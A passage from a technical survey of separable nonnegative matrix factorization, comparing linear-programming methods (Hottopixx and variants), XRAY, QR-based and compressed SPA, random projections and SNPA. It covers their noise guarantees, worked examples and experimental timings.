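$$\varepsilon < \frac{\omega\kappa}{99(r+1)}, \qquad\text{with an error of at most}\qquad \frac{49(r+1)}{\kappa}\,\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon.$$

In a test with 40 components, three copies of each pure column, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.046$, Hottopixx alone found 35 percent of the components. With clustering it found 95 percent, and the clustering took about 5 percent of the time the linear program took.

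An error proportional to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ is unavoidable for any method that is given only the data and the noise level. Gillis built a noisy matrix that could have come from three components or from four, with every pair of its columns at least $\varepsilon/\alpha$ apart. Any method's output is therefore wrong by about that much for one of the two origins. The method of Arora and colleagues achieves an error of this order, but it needs $\alpha$ as an input. In 2012 it was not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do so without $\alpha$.

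### Removing an input

Hottopixx fails in the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ because it requires the trace to equal $r$. Gillis and Luce drop this constraint, require positive objective coefficients $p_i$, and replace the error limit $2\varepsilon$ with $\rho\varepsilon$ for a parameter $\rho$. Their program minimizes the sum of the diagonal entries weighted by $p_i$. In the example with $\rho = 2$, the diagonal becomes $(0.6, 0.6, 0)$, since the two pure columns can reproduce the midpoint exactly. For $\rho \ge 1$, the algorithm selects every column whose diagonal entry is above one half, so it does not need to know $r$.

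The noise limit is largest at $\rho = 1$, where it is $\kappa(1-\beta)/15$. It does not depend on $r$, whereas the limit for Hottopixx with ten components is $\kappa(1-\beta)/99$. Gillis and Luce also proved that no analysis can raise their limit by more than a factor of 7.5. But if pure columns have near-copies, their method again needs clustering, and its known guarantee is the same as that of clustered Hottopixx.

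Another version avoids normalising the data. With normalised columns, the program limits the relative error, so it has to reproduce a nearly empty column as carefully as a long document. Gillis and Luce instead limit the absolute error of the original columns and change the cap to

$$\|x_i\|_1\, C_{ij} \;\le\; \|x_j\|_1\, C_{ii}.$$

This allows the recipe for a long column to contain several units of a short one.

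In many applications, a rough value of $r$ is easier to obtain than the noise level. Mizutani (2021), in *Refinement of Hottopixx Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability*, therefore keeps the trace at $r$ and turns the error limit into the objective:

$$\min_{C}\; \max_j \Big\|x_j - \sum_i C_{ij}x_i\Big\|_1,$$

subject to the other Hottopixx constraints. This needs no new argument when the pure columns are isolated. The matrix $C_0$ has an error of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the best $C$ has one too and satisfies all the constraints of Hottopixx. Gillis's proof uses only those constraints, never the costs $p_i$, so the same noise limit applies. Without the costs, however, nothing makes the program choose between exact copies, so one must remove them first. For near-copies, Mizutani adapts the clustering so that it also works without $\varepsilon$, with somewhat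 worse constants.

### Counting rows, and storing fewer of them

One could also look directly for a $C$ with as few nonzero rows as possible. This is a combinatorial problem, so researchers replace the number of rows by the sum of the largest entries in each row. Nguyen, Fu and Wu (2021), in *Memory-Efficient Convex Optimization for Self-Dictionary Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe the resulting convex problem as

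$$\min_{C \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|X - XC\|_F^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_j C_{ij} \quad\text{such that each column of } C \text{ sums to one},$$

where the first term is half the sum of all squared errors and $\lambda$ sets the price of using another row. In the three-column example, the identity matrix also reproduces the data, but it has a row sum of 3, compared with 2 for the correct $C$. The linear programs use the same measure in disguise. Because of the cap, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so the trace equals the sum of the row maxima.

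Esser et al. and Elhamifar et al. proposed row-sparse models before Hottopixx. According to Bittorf et al., Esser et al. proved recovery as the noise tends to zero, under a restricted noise model and after removing near-duplicates. Elhamifar et al. proved recovery for noiseless data without duplicates.

All these models have $n^2$ unknowns. For $n = 100{,}000$, the matrix $C$ takes up 74.5 gigabytes in double precision. Nguyen and colleagues avoid storing it in full by using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s that adds one ingredient at a time. In its simplest form, it minimises only the squared error. For each data column $x$, it starts with an empty recipe $c = 0$ and repeats two steps for $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$:

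$$j = \arg\min_i\; x_i^\top (Xc - x), \qquad c \;\leftarrow\; \frac{t}{t+2}\,c + \frac{2}{t+2}\,e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the recipe that consists of column $j$ alone. The first step minimises a linear function over the data columns. Without noise, such a function reaches its minimum at a corner of their convex hull, so the algorithm picks a pure column unless there is a tie.

Replace the midpoint in the example by $x = (0.6, 0.4)$. The first round picks $x_1$, the second $x_2$, and they continue to alternate. The amounts of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the recipe are

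$$(1, 0) \to \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right) \to \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac13\right) \to (0.4, 0.6) \to (0.6, 0.4),$$

and the mixture never enters its own recipe, although using it would give zero error immediately. (The original midpoint would cause a three-way tie in the first round.) If every choice is pure, only $r$ rows of $C$ are ever in use. With $r = 20$ and $n = 100{,}000$, that means 2 million numbers instead of 10 billion. The running time does not shrink in the same way, since one round over all columns still takes on the order of $mn^2$ operations for dense data.

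Under noise, the guarantee requires a gap between the smallest and second-smallest values in the first step, which Nguyen and colleagues admit is hard to check. It also excludes repeated pure columns. Their full method, MERIT, adds a smooth version of the row penalty to favor rows already in use. One theorem shows that the best solution then identifies the pure columns, and another shows that the algorithm uses only their rows. But the first theorem requires a small $\lambda$, while the second requires one that grows at least in proportion to $n$, so both conditions are hard to satisfy together.

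### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants for SPA. "Clustered" means the procedure for near-copies. The two variants of Hottopixx are the programs that do without $r$ and without $\varepsilon$.

| Method | Inputs | Admissible noise | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per column | $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha^2/(20+13\alpha)$ | $(10/\alpha + 6)\,\varepsilon$ | $n$ linear programs |
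| Hottopixx | $r$, $\varepsilon$ | $\kappa(1-\beta)/(9(r+1))$ | $\varepsilon$ | one program, about $n^2 + mn$ unknowns |
| Hottopixx, clustered | $r$, $\varepsilon$ | $\omega\kappa/(99(r+1))$ | $(49(r+1)/\kappa + 2)\,\varepsilon$ | same |
| Without $r$ ($\rho = 1$) | $\varepsilon$ | $\kappa(1-\beta)/15$ | $\varepsilon$ | same |
| Without $r$, clustered ($\rho = 2$) | $\varepsilon$ | $\omega\kappa/(99(r+1))$ | $(49(r+1)/\kappa + 2)\,\varepsilon$ | same |
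| Without $\varepsilon$ | $r$ | $\kappa(1-\beta)/(9(r+1))$ | $\varepsilon$ | same |
| Without $\varepsilon$, clustered | $r$ | $\omega\kappa/(578(r+1))$ | $136(r+1)\,\varepsilon/\kappa$ | same |
| Frank–Wolfe, no penalty | $r$, $\varepsilon$ | depends on the unknown gap | $\varepsilon$ | about $nr$ stored weights |
| SPA | $r$ | $\sigma_r/(\sqrt r\,\mathcal{K}^2)$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}^2$ | about $2mnr$ operations |

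SPA and Frank–Wolfe measure noise and error by Euclidean length, and all the other methods use the 1-norm. The 1-norm of a column with $m$ entries can be up to $\sqrt m$ times its Euclidean length, so the same noise may have a much larger $\varepsilon$ in the upper rows. In two dimensions the factor is at most 1.41, which permits a rough comparison for the components $(a, 1-a)$ and $(1-a, a)$. Here $\alpha = \omega = 2(2a-1)$ and $\kappa = (2a-1)/a$. If no mixed column contains more than half of either component, so that $\beta = 0.5$, the formulas give these values:

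| Method | Noise limit, $a = 0.75$ | Error | Noise limit, $a = 0.51$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per column | 0.030 | $16\,\varepsilon$ | 0.000078 | $256\,\varepsilon$ |
| Hottopixx | 0.012 | $\varepsilon$ | 0.00073 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Hottopixx, clustered | 0.0022 | $223\,\varepsilon$ | 0.0000053 | $3{,}751\,\varepsilon$ |
| Without $r$ | 0.022 | $\varepsilon$ | 0.0013 | $\varepsilon$ |
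| SPA | 0.00062 | $201\,\varepsilon$ | 0.00000005 | $100{,}041\,\varepsilon$ |

The linear programs' advantage over SPA grows as the components become more similar. For isolated pure columns, their noise limit falls in proportion to $\kappa$, whereas SPA's falls roughly with the cube of $\sigma_r(W)$. This comparison overstates the advantage of the programs that depend on $\beta$, since SPA allows mixtures arbitrarily close to a pure column. The clustered version also allows such mixtures, and its limit at $a = 0.51$ is still about a hundred times higher than SPA's.

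The linear programs can also have a guarantee when the components are linearly dependent, because $\kappa$ can still be positive as long as no component is a nonnegative combination of the others. SPA cannot find all the components in this case, even without noise.

### Timings and tests

Bittorf and colleagues did not use a standard solver for their large data sets. They wrote a parallel program that takes small gradient steps on randomly chosen parts of the data and gradually adjusts the trace towards $r$. It usually leaves the penalties for exceeding the error limit unchanged, so in practice it does not need $\varepsilon$. On a machine with 12 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, it took these times to select 100 features:

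| Data | Features | Documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,600 | 64,000 | 338 |
| ClueWeb09 (people and places on web pages) | 44,739 | 351,849 | 478 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 47,153 | 781,265 | 430 |

The features are the columns of $X$ here, so $C$ has about 2.2 billion entries for RCV1. The program found the correct features in the synthetic data. On RCV1, a classifier that used 1,500 selected features mislabelled 7 percent of the articles, compared with 5.5 percent when it used all 47,153. An approximate solution is therefore feasible at this scale, though SPA needs far less computation, as its run on the 20 Newsgroups collection showed.

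In over 2,000 small synthetic experiments, Bittorf and colleagues compared Hottopixx with the method of Arora and colleagues, but not with SPA. Hottopixx had smaller errors and was at least a hundred times faster. Solving the linear program exactly was usually the most accurate approach, but took too long for larger matrices.

Gillis and Luce compared SPA with linear programs solved exactly, on matrices with 50 rows, 100 columns and ten components. Either the mixed columns had random Dirichlet weights, or half of them were midpoints pushed outwards as in the tests of SPA's variants. The noise affected all entries of a column (dense), about a quarter of them (sparse) or a single one (pointwise). The linear programs were given the true noise level. The table shows the highest noise level, in the 1-norm, at which each method found at least 99 percent of the pure columns on average over 25 matrices.

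| Mixtures and noise | Hottopixx | SPA | Without $r$, $\rho = 1$ | Without $r$, $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, dense | 0.014 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.137 |
| Random, sparse | 0.018 | 0.154 | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Random, pointwise | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| Midpoints, dense | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Midpoints, sparse | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.055 |
| Midpoints, pointwise | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.075 |
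| Seconds per matrix | 2.5–4.4 | under 0.1 | 20.5–88.1 | 10.5–56.9 |

Hottopixx does worse than SPA in every test, despite its better worst-case bound. Without the trace constraint and with $\rho = 1$, the linear program does better than SPA everywhere, but only slightly when the noise is dense. Its large advantage under pointwise noise comes largely from the choice of norm. Dense Gaussian noise in 50 entries has a 1-norm nearly six times its Euclidean length, while for noise in a single entry the two are equal. For random mixtures, SPA's limits of 0.220 under dense noise and 0.052 under pointwise noise therefore correspond to Euclidean lengths of about 0.04 and 0.05, so SPA tolerates about the same Euclidean noise in both cases. The linear program gains under pointwise noise because its error limit is a 1-norm, which suits noise concentrated in a few entries.

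The linear programs are slower than greedy selection. A standard solver took about a minute on even a small 100-by-100 matrix, and Gillis and Luce left an implementation for large real data to future work.

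## How are unmixed columns found in very large matrices?

SPA reads the whole data matrix once for every component it selects. If the matrix fills several disks, reading it takes longer than the arithmetic. SPA also needs columns whose weights sum to at most one, so most data must be normalised first. The XRAY algorithm in *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur, 2012) avoids this requirement by working directly with the cone of the data.

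### Growing a cone one edge at a time

XRAY starts with a cone that contains only the origin and repeats three steps $r$ times:

1. Choose a data column $x_i$ outside the current cone. Its residual $r_i$ is $x_i$ minus the nearest point of the cone.
2. Select the column $x_j$ with the highest score
$$\frac{r_i^\top x_j}{p^\top x_j},$$
where $p$ is a fixed vector with only positive entries.
3. Fit every data column as a nonnegative combination of the selected columns, by nonnegative least squares, and compute the new residuals.

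The numerator keeps XRAY from selecting the same column twice. After the fit in step 3, $r_i^\top x$ cannot be positive for any selected column $x$. If it were, adding more of $x$ would bring the fit closer to $x_i$. But $r_i^\top x_i$ equals the squared length of $r_i$, which is positive, so the highest score always belongs to a new column.

The denominator prevents a mixture from scoring highest just because it has a large norm. Dividing $x_j$ by $p^\top x_j$ rescales it to lie on the slice of the cone where $p^\top x = 1$. On this slice, every mixture is a weighted average of pure columns, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. If only one column has the highest score, it must therefore be pure. The entries of $p$ are positive so that $p^\top x_j$ is positive for every nonzero column. Kumar and colleagues set all of them to one, which makes the denominator the column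 sum.

The four columns on which SPA failed without normalisation show the effect. They are the components $(4,0)$ and $(1,2)$, their midpoint, and three times the midpoint. If XRAY always uses the longest residual, it starts with $(7.5, 3)$:

| | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1) | (7.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: product with (7.5, 3) | 30 | 13.5 | 21.75 | 65.25 |
| Round 1: score | **7.5** | 4.5 | 6.21 | 6.21 |
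| Residual after fitting to (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Round 2: product with (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Round 2: score | 0 | **2** | 0.86 | 0.86 |

XRAY selects the two components. Without the denominator, it would have selected the long mixture in the first round.

In this example, projecting onto the cone gives the same residuals as projecting onto a subspace. The residuals differ when the best fit in the subspace needs negative weights. The rhombus from the first section has four extreme columns in a three-dimensional subspace, and the upper column equals left plus right minus lower. Once SPA has selected the other three, the upper column has residual zero, so SPA cannot select it. XRAY cannot subtract the lower column, so the upper column still has a residual of $(0, 0, 0.25, -0.25)$, and XRAY selects it next.

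### Which residual to use

Without noise, any column outside the cone will do in step 1. Kumar and colleagues tried three choices:

- "rand" takes a random column outside the cone.
- "max" takes the column with the longest residual.
- "dist" takes the column whose residual has the largest positive products with the data as a whole, measured by $\|(r_i^\top X)_+\|_2$, where the plus sign replaces negative entries by zero.

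A fourth version, "greedy", skips the choice and uses all residuals at once. It selects the column that reduces the total squared error most if every residual may use a nonnegative amount of it. This gives the score

$$\frac{\|(R^\top x_j)_+\|_2^2}{\|x_j\|_2^2}.$$

The greedy version can fail even on clean data, because a column in the middle of the data may reduce the total error more than one at the edge. In the example above, both copies of the mixture score 89.1 in the first round, compared with 79.5 for $(4,0)$ and 48.7 for $(1,2)$, so greedy XRAY selects a mixture first. It then selects $(1,2)$ and finds $(4,0)$ only in a third round.

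### XRAY under noise

Kumar and colleagues proved that XRAY is correct for exactly separable data and left a formal noise analysis to future work. The score in step 2 is a linear function on the slice, like the one in VCA, so a mixture's score can come arbitrarily close to the winning score. Without noise, columns may tie, and XRAY must then run again on the tied columns to separate the pure ones from the mixtures.

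A small example shows how noise can turn a tie into an error. Let the components be the three unit vectors, and let the data also contain the midpoint of the first two and a long mixture, $(2,2,1)$. Noise raises the third entry of the first two pure columns from zero to a small $\eta$. Both "max" and "dist" start from the long mixture, and with column sums in the denominator the scores are:

| $(1,0,\eta)$ | $(0,1,\eta)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0.5,0.5,0)$ | $(2,2,1)$ |
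|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 - \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}$ | $2 - \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}$ | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |

The midpoint wins for every positive $\eta$. XRAY then selects the third component and one of the first two, and the remaining one is 0.71 away from the nearest selected column, however small the noise. A bound like SPA's, in which the error shrinks with the noise, is therefore impossible for these two versions on unnormalised data with $p$ equal to all ones. (Another $p$ would break this particular tie, and SPA finds all three components after normalisation if $\eta$ is small.)

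Kumar and colleagues tested XRAY on matrices with 200 rows, 20 pure columns and 190 mixtures, with Gaussian noise added to every entry. The "max" version of XRAY found the most pure columns, followed by "dist" and SPA. The "rand" version found every pure column without noise but did much worse with it. The greedy version missed some columns even without noise, but with noise it did about as well as SPA and better than Hottopixx.

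A later version, RobustXray, replaces the squared error with losses that are less sensitive to outliers. *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (Bouwmans, Sobral and colleagues, 2015) reports that RobustXray did better under noise than a standard solver for robust principal component analysis.

### Text experiments

For text, Kumar and colleagues used words as columns and documents as rows, so the selected columns were anchor words. They trained a classifier on 5 percent of the documents, using the selected words as features, and tested it on the rest. The greedy version was more accurate than SPA and Hottopixx on all three collections, and the "dist" version was more accurate than both on two. Conventional NMF also did well, especially with few topics, but its results varied with the starting point.

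SPA and Hottopixx had to select from normalised columns in this comparison, which may explain much of their deficit. XRAY itself lost a lot of accuracy when Kumar and colleagues normalised its input. These are the percentages of correctly classified documents with 100 selected words:

| Collection (documents × words) | "dist", column sums of one | "dist", unnormalised | Greedy, column sums of one | Greedy, unnormalised |
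|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT-2 (9,394 × 19,528) | 21.1 | 84.5 | 31.7 | 91.9 |
| BBC (2,225 × 9,635) | 58.6 | 87.7 | 75.4 | 87.8 |
| Reuters (7,285 × 18,221) | 51.9 | 64.5 | 55.7 | 83.0 |

Rescaling a column changes which residual "dist" chooses and how much each residual counts in the greedy version, but it doesn't change the column's own score, which is already divided by the column's size. After normalisation, a word that occurs in three documents has as much influence as one that occurs in thousands, so rare words probably distort the selection. For the Lewinsky scandal, XRAY's list of anchor and top words begins with "lewinsky", "monica" and "grand", while SPA's begins with "acknowledging", "constitute" and "contact".

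The program never stores the residuals. It computes the $n \times n$ matrix $X^\top X$ once and derives all the scores from it, so the cost depends on how many pairs of words occur together. With eight cores, selecting 100 words took the following times:

| Data | Documents | Words | Nonzeros in $X^\top X$ | Memory | Greedy XRAY | Hottopixx, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Twitter | 124,708 | 25,998 | 1.8 million | 1 GB | 9.8 s | 637 s |
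| RCV1 | 781,265 | 43,001 | 172 million | 3.6 GB | 409 s | 3,889 s |
| ClueWeb09 | 351,849 | 44,739 | 1.99 billion | 30.2 GB | 1,147 s | 3,914 s |

The comparison with Hottopixx depends heavily on hardware and settings. In the earlier test by Bittorf and colleagues, on 12 cores, Hottopixx took less than half of XRAY's time on the ClueWeb09 data. XRAY also slows down quickly as $r$ grows. On RCV1, finding 100 words took six times as long as finding 50.

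### Shrinking a tall matrix to a small square

Many scientific data sets have billions of rows but only a few dozen columns. Benson, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable methods for nonnegative matrix factorizations of near-separable tall-and-skinny matrices*, showed that an $n \times n$ matrix is then enough to select the columns and compute the weights. Let $X = QR$, where $Q$ has $n$ orthonormal columns and $R$ is an upper triangular $n \times n$ matrix. Since $Q^\top Q = I$,

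$$X^\top X = R^\top Q^\top Q R = R^\top R.$$

The columns of $R$ therefore have the same lengths and the same angles between them as the columns of $X$. SPA uses nothing else, so it selects the same columns from $R$ as from $X$, with or without noise. The same holds for greedy XRAY. If $K$ is the set of selected columns, then for every nonnegative $y$

$$\|X_K\,y - x_i\|_2 = \|Q(R_K\,y - r_i)\|_2 = \|R_K\,y - r_i\|_2,$$

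where $r_i$ is now column $i$ of $R$. The weights and the fitting error therefore also come from the small matrix, which makes it cheap to try many values of $r$. The singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ works in the same way, with $\Sigma V^\top$ in place of $R$.

$R$ can have negative entries and its column sums differ from those of $X$, so they can't be used to normalise $X$. Benson and colleagues instead compute the column sums of $X$ while computing $R$, put them in a diagonal matrix $D$, and use $XD^{-1} = Q(RD^{-1})$. The linear programs of the previous section can't be reduced exactly in this way, because they measure errors in the 1-norm, which $Q$ does not preserve.

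A cluster can compute $R$ in a single pass over the data. Each machine takes a block of rows $X_b$ and computes its triangular factor $R_b$. One machine then stacks these small factors and factorizes the stack. The result is correct because

$$X^\top X = \sum_b X_b^\top X_b = \sum_b R_b^\top R_b.$$

The machines do not need to form $Q$. One could also compute $R$ from the sum of the products $X_b^\top X_b$, but this squares the condition number and loses accuracy.

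Benson and colleagues used a cluster with 10 machines and 40 cores for three data sets:

| Data | Rows | Columns | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 20 components | 200 million | 200 | 286 GB |
| Heat-transfer simulations | 4.9 billion | 64 | about 2 TB |
| Pairs of blood cells | 1.6 billion | 25 | 345 GB |

On the synthetic data, SPA found all 20 pure columns, and greedy XRAY needed 21 selections to cover them. Adding a small amount of noise did not change these results. In the heat-transfer data, each column holds simulations of a steel block with a foam bubble of a particular radius. With ten selected columns, every other column was a combination of just two of them, the nearest on either side. The blood-cell data fitted much less well, and SPA's error stayed large until it had selected 22 of the 25 columns. The blood-cell matrix is also a weaker test of scalability than its size suggests,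 because it is the Kronecker product of a $40{,}000 \times 5$ table $A$ with itself. If $R_A$ is the triangular factor of $A$, then $R = R_A \otimes R_A$, which can be computed without building the 345 GB matrix.

Benson and colleagues give no running times for these factorizations. *Direct QR factorizations for tall-and-skinny matrices in MapReduce architectures* (Benson, Gleich and Demmel, 2013) reports times for the QR step on a cluster with the same specifications. Reading a matrix of 500 million rows and 50 columns (184 GB) took 253 seconds, and a full factorization, including $Q$, took 3,090 seconds. At that reading speed, one pass over the heat-transfer data would take about 46 minutes, and plain SPA would need ten passes to select ten columns.

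The method must hold an $n \times n$ matrix in memory, which limits it to about 30,000 columns on a machine with somewhat more than 8 GB.

### Random compression

A QR factorization does not make $X$ smaller if $X$ has more columns than rows. Tepper and Sapiro (2015), in *Compressed Nonnegative Matrix Factorization is Fast and Accurate*, instead multiply $X$ by a random Gaussian matrix with $r + 10$ columns, compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ of the result, and select columns from $Q^\top X$, which has only $r + 10$ rows.

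If $X$ has rank $r$, this almost surely loses nothing. With noise, a theorem that Tepper and Sapiro take from earlier work bounds the expected size of the lost part, $X - QQ^\top X$. For $r = 20$, the expected size is at most 1.8 times the error of the best rank-20 approximation, where both are measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. This bound does not directly show that SPA finds the right columns. But if compression changes no column by more than $\eta$, then $QQ^\top X$ is near-separable with noise of at most $\varepsilon + \eta$, and the theorem of Gillis and Vavasis for SPA applies with that noise level. The resulting guarantee is weak for large $n$, because the bound on the lost part only limits the total over all columns, and most of the loss could be in a single column.

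Tepper and Sapiro used the method to select representative frames from films. For a clip of 120 frames with 691,200 values each, compressed SPA selected six frames in 2.3 seconds, compared with 18.8 seconds for SPA after a QR factorization. Compressed SPA also had a lower relative error (0.42 versus 0.54), perhaps because compression removed variation that six frames cannot reproduce. They also selected 130 frames from an entire film in 5 hours and 46 minutes on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The film's matrix took up 391 GB, with 6.2 million rows and 15,691 columns.

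### Random directions and voting

An even simpler method projects all columns onto a random line and keeps the two at the ends. After normalisation and without noise, both are pure, for the same reason as in VCA. *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization* (Damle and Sun, 2014) shows that on the order of $r \log r$ random lines are enough to find all $r$ vertices with high probability.

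The constant depends on the shape of the polytope. If all 20 vertices are equally likely to land at an end when the points are projected onto a random line, each has a 10 percent chance per line, and about 73 lines find all of them with 99 percent probability. A blunt vertex with a 0.1 percent chance per line needs about 4,600 lines to be found with the same probability.

With noise, slightly displaced mixtures also appear at the ends. Divide-and-conquer anchoring, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2013, deals with them by voting. *Quantum Divide-and-Conquer Anchoring for Separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes the method as counting how often each column appears at an end and keeping the $r$ most frequent columns. This removes mixtures that rarely appear at an end, but it can also remove a pure column at a blunt corner. Near-copies of a pure column split its votes,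 so several copies of one component can displace another component.

*A Quantum-inspired Classical Algorithm for Separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019) presents an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the logarithm of the matrix dimensions but grows quickly with $r$. This running time must exclude the work of putting the data into a suitable structure, because just reading a dense $m \times n$ matrix takes $mn$ steps.

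For dense data, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Arithmetic | Passes over $X$ to select columns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | $2mnr$ | $r$ | holds under noise |
| XRAY, "dist" | order $mn^2 + n^2r^2$, plus the fits | 1 | exact without noise |
| XRAY, greedy | order $mn^2 + n^2r^2$, plus the fits | 1 | none |
| QR, then SPA | about $2mn^2$ | 1 | same as SPA |
| Compression, then SPA | about $4mn(r+10)$ | 2 | SPA's, with added noise $\eta$ |
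| Random lines | order $mnr\log r$ | 1 | all vertices with high probability, without noise |

Plain SPA selects columns with the least arithmetic, so if the matrix fits in memory, there is little reason to reduce it first. The other methods save time when reading the data is the bottleneck or when comparing many values of $r$.

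## Can there be more components than dimensions?

Each projection in SPA removes one dimension from the data, so SPA can select at most $\text{rank}(W)$ columns. Separability doesn't impose this limit. A cone has at most two edges in two dimensions, but it can have any number in three. For example, the 100 columns $(1, t, t^2)$ with $t = 0, 1, \dots, 99$ lie on a parabola, and because a parabola has no straight stretches, none of them is a mixture of the others. They could be 100 components of a separable matrix, but SPA would find only three.

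A multispectral camera usually records between 3 and 15 wavelength bands (Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues, 2020, *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*), and a landscape can easily contain more materials than that. Neural network researchers also look for more features than a layer has dimensions. T-SPA can gain one extra component by subtracting the first selected column, but only if the flat space through the components contains the origin.

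### Projecting onto a hull

The successive nonnegative projection algorithm (SNPA), which Gillis (2013) introduced in *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation*, keeps SPA's selection rule but changes the projection:

1. Start with $R = X$ and an empty list $\mathcal{J}$ of selected columns.
2. Add the column with the longest residual to $\mathcal{J}$.
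3. For every data column $x_j$, find the nearest point in the convex hull of the origin and the selected columns:
$$\min_{h}\; \|x_j - X_{\mathcal{J}}\,h\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad h \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i h_i \le 1.$$
The new residual is $x_j$ minus this point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains $r$ columns or all residuals are zero.

In this example, the four components are $(0,0,2)$, $(1,0,2)$, $(0,1,2)$ and $(1,1,2)$, the corners of a square in three dimensions, and the data also contain the centre of the square. The table shows the squared length of each residual.

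| | (0,0,2) | (1,0,2) | (0,1,2) | (1,1,2) | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 | 5 | **6** | 4.5 |
| After selecting (1,1,2) | **1.33** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After selecting (0,0,2) | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After selecting (1,0,2), SPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After selecting (1,0,2), SNPA | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms agree for three selections. The three selected columns span the whole space, so SPA can write the fourth as

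$$(0,1,2) = (0,0,2) + (1,1,2) - (1,0,2)$$

and its residual vanishes. SNPA does not allow the negative weight. The nearest point it can reach is the centre of the square, which leaves a squared residual of 0.5, and SNPA selects the fourth component.

Without noise, a mixture can never have a longer residual than all its components. Let $x = \sum_i h_i w_i$, and let $p_i$ be the point of the current hull nearest to $w_i$. The same mixture of these points, $\sum_i h_i p_i$, also lies in the hull, so the residual of $x$ is at most as long as

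$$\Big\|\sum_i h_i\,(w_i - p_i)\Big\|_2.$$

This is a mixture of the components' residuals, and it is strictly shorter than the longest of them unless the residuals involved are equal. The algorithm therefore selects a pure column, provided that no remaining component lies in the hull and no two remaining components have the same residual. In SPA's proof, both conditions follow from the linear independence of $W$.

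### When two residuals coincide

The second condition can fail even for components that are far apart. In a small example from Gillis, the components are $(4,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$. SNPA selects $(4,0)$ first, which leaves the other two, and every mixture of them, with the same residual, $(0,1)$. If the data contain their midpoint and noise moves it from $(2,1)$ to $(2, 1+\eta)$, SNPA selects the midpoint second and $(3,1)$ third. It misses $(1,1)$, and the closest point it selects is about 1 away, however small $\eta$ is.

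The error bound for SNPA therefore replaces $\sigma_r(W)$ by a quantity $\beta(W)$ that measures both dangers. (It is unrelated to the largest weight $\beta$ in the linear programs.) It is the smaller of two numbers:

- the shortest residual that any component has after projection onto the hull of the origin and all the other components;
- $1/\sqrt2$ times the smallest distance between the residuals of two components, over all the sets of other components that one could project onto.

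With $C = 1 + 144\,K(W)^2/\beta(W)^2$, SNPA finds every component to within $C\varepsilon$ if the weights of each column sum to at most one and

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{\beta(W)^2}{128\,K(W)\,C}.$$

The original theorem has two more limits on the noise, but for squared Euclidean length they are never stricter than this one. A summary of the theorem in the same paper gives an error of order $\varepsilon\,(K(W)/\beta(W))^3$, but the explicit constant shows that an exponent of 2 is enough.

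The noise SNPA can tolerate scales with the fourth power of $\beta(W)$, whereas SPA's tolerance scales roughly with the cube of $\sigma_r(W)$. The extra power arises because the nearest point of a hull is less stable than a projection onto a subspace. If the selected columns are off by $\bar\varepsilon$, the proof allows the nearest point to move by up to $\sqrt{12K(W)\,\bar\varepsilon}$. But $\beta(W)$ is never smaller than $\sigma_r(W)$ and can be much larger when the components are nearly dependent. If $W$ has rank $r$, SNPA also has a guarantee of the same order as SPA's, with a constant of 144 instead of 80. Barbarino and Gillis leave open whether SNPA's bounds are tight.

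The square shows how pessimistic $\beta(W)$ can be. Projecting onto $(0,0,2)$ and $(1,0,2)$ alone would leave the other two corners with the same residual, $(0,1,0)$, so $\beta(W) = 0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee. But SNPA selects $(1,1,2)$ first, so it never projects onto that pair alone. Gillis notes that the proof needs only the sets that SNPA actually reaches. For the square, considering only those sets raises the value from 0 to about 0.65, and the error is then at most about 2,075 times the noise, for noise below 0.0000006.

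### Speed and accuracy in tests

According to Gillis, SNPA takes on the order of $mnr$ operations, the same as SPA. The constant is much larger, because in every round SNPA solves a small constrained least-squares problem for each column, and the implementation allows up to 500 gradient steps per problem.

The main test used 20 random components in only ten dimensions. In one version, the data contained two copies of each component and 200 random mixtures, with Gaussian noise on every entry. In the other, the data contained all 190 midpoints between pairs of components, pushed outwards. The table shows the largest noise parameter at which each algorithm found all 20 components, or 95 percent of them, over 25 matrices.

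| | SPA | SNPA | XRAY ("max") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures, all found | 0 | 0.017 | 0.0076 |
| Random mixtures, 95% found | 0 | 0.089 | 0.061 |
| Midpoints, all found | 0 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Midpoints, 95% found | 0 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Seconds, random mixtures | under 0.01 | 7.67 | 1.16 |

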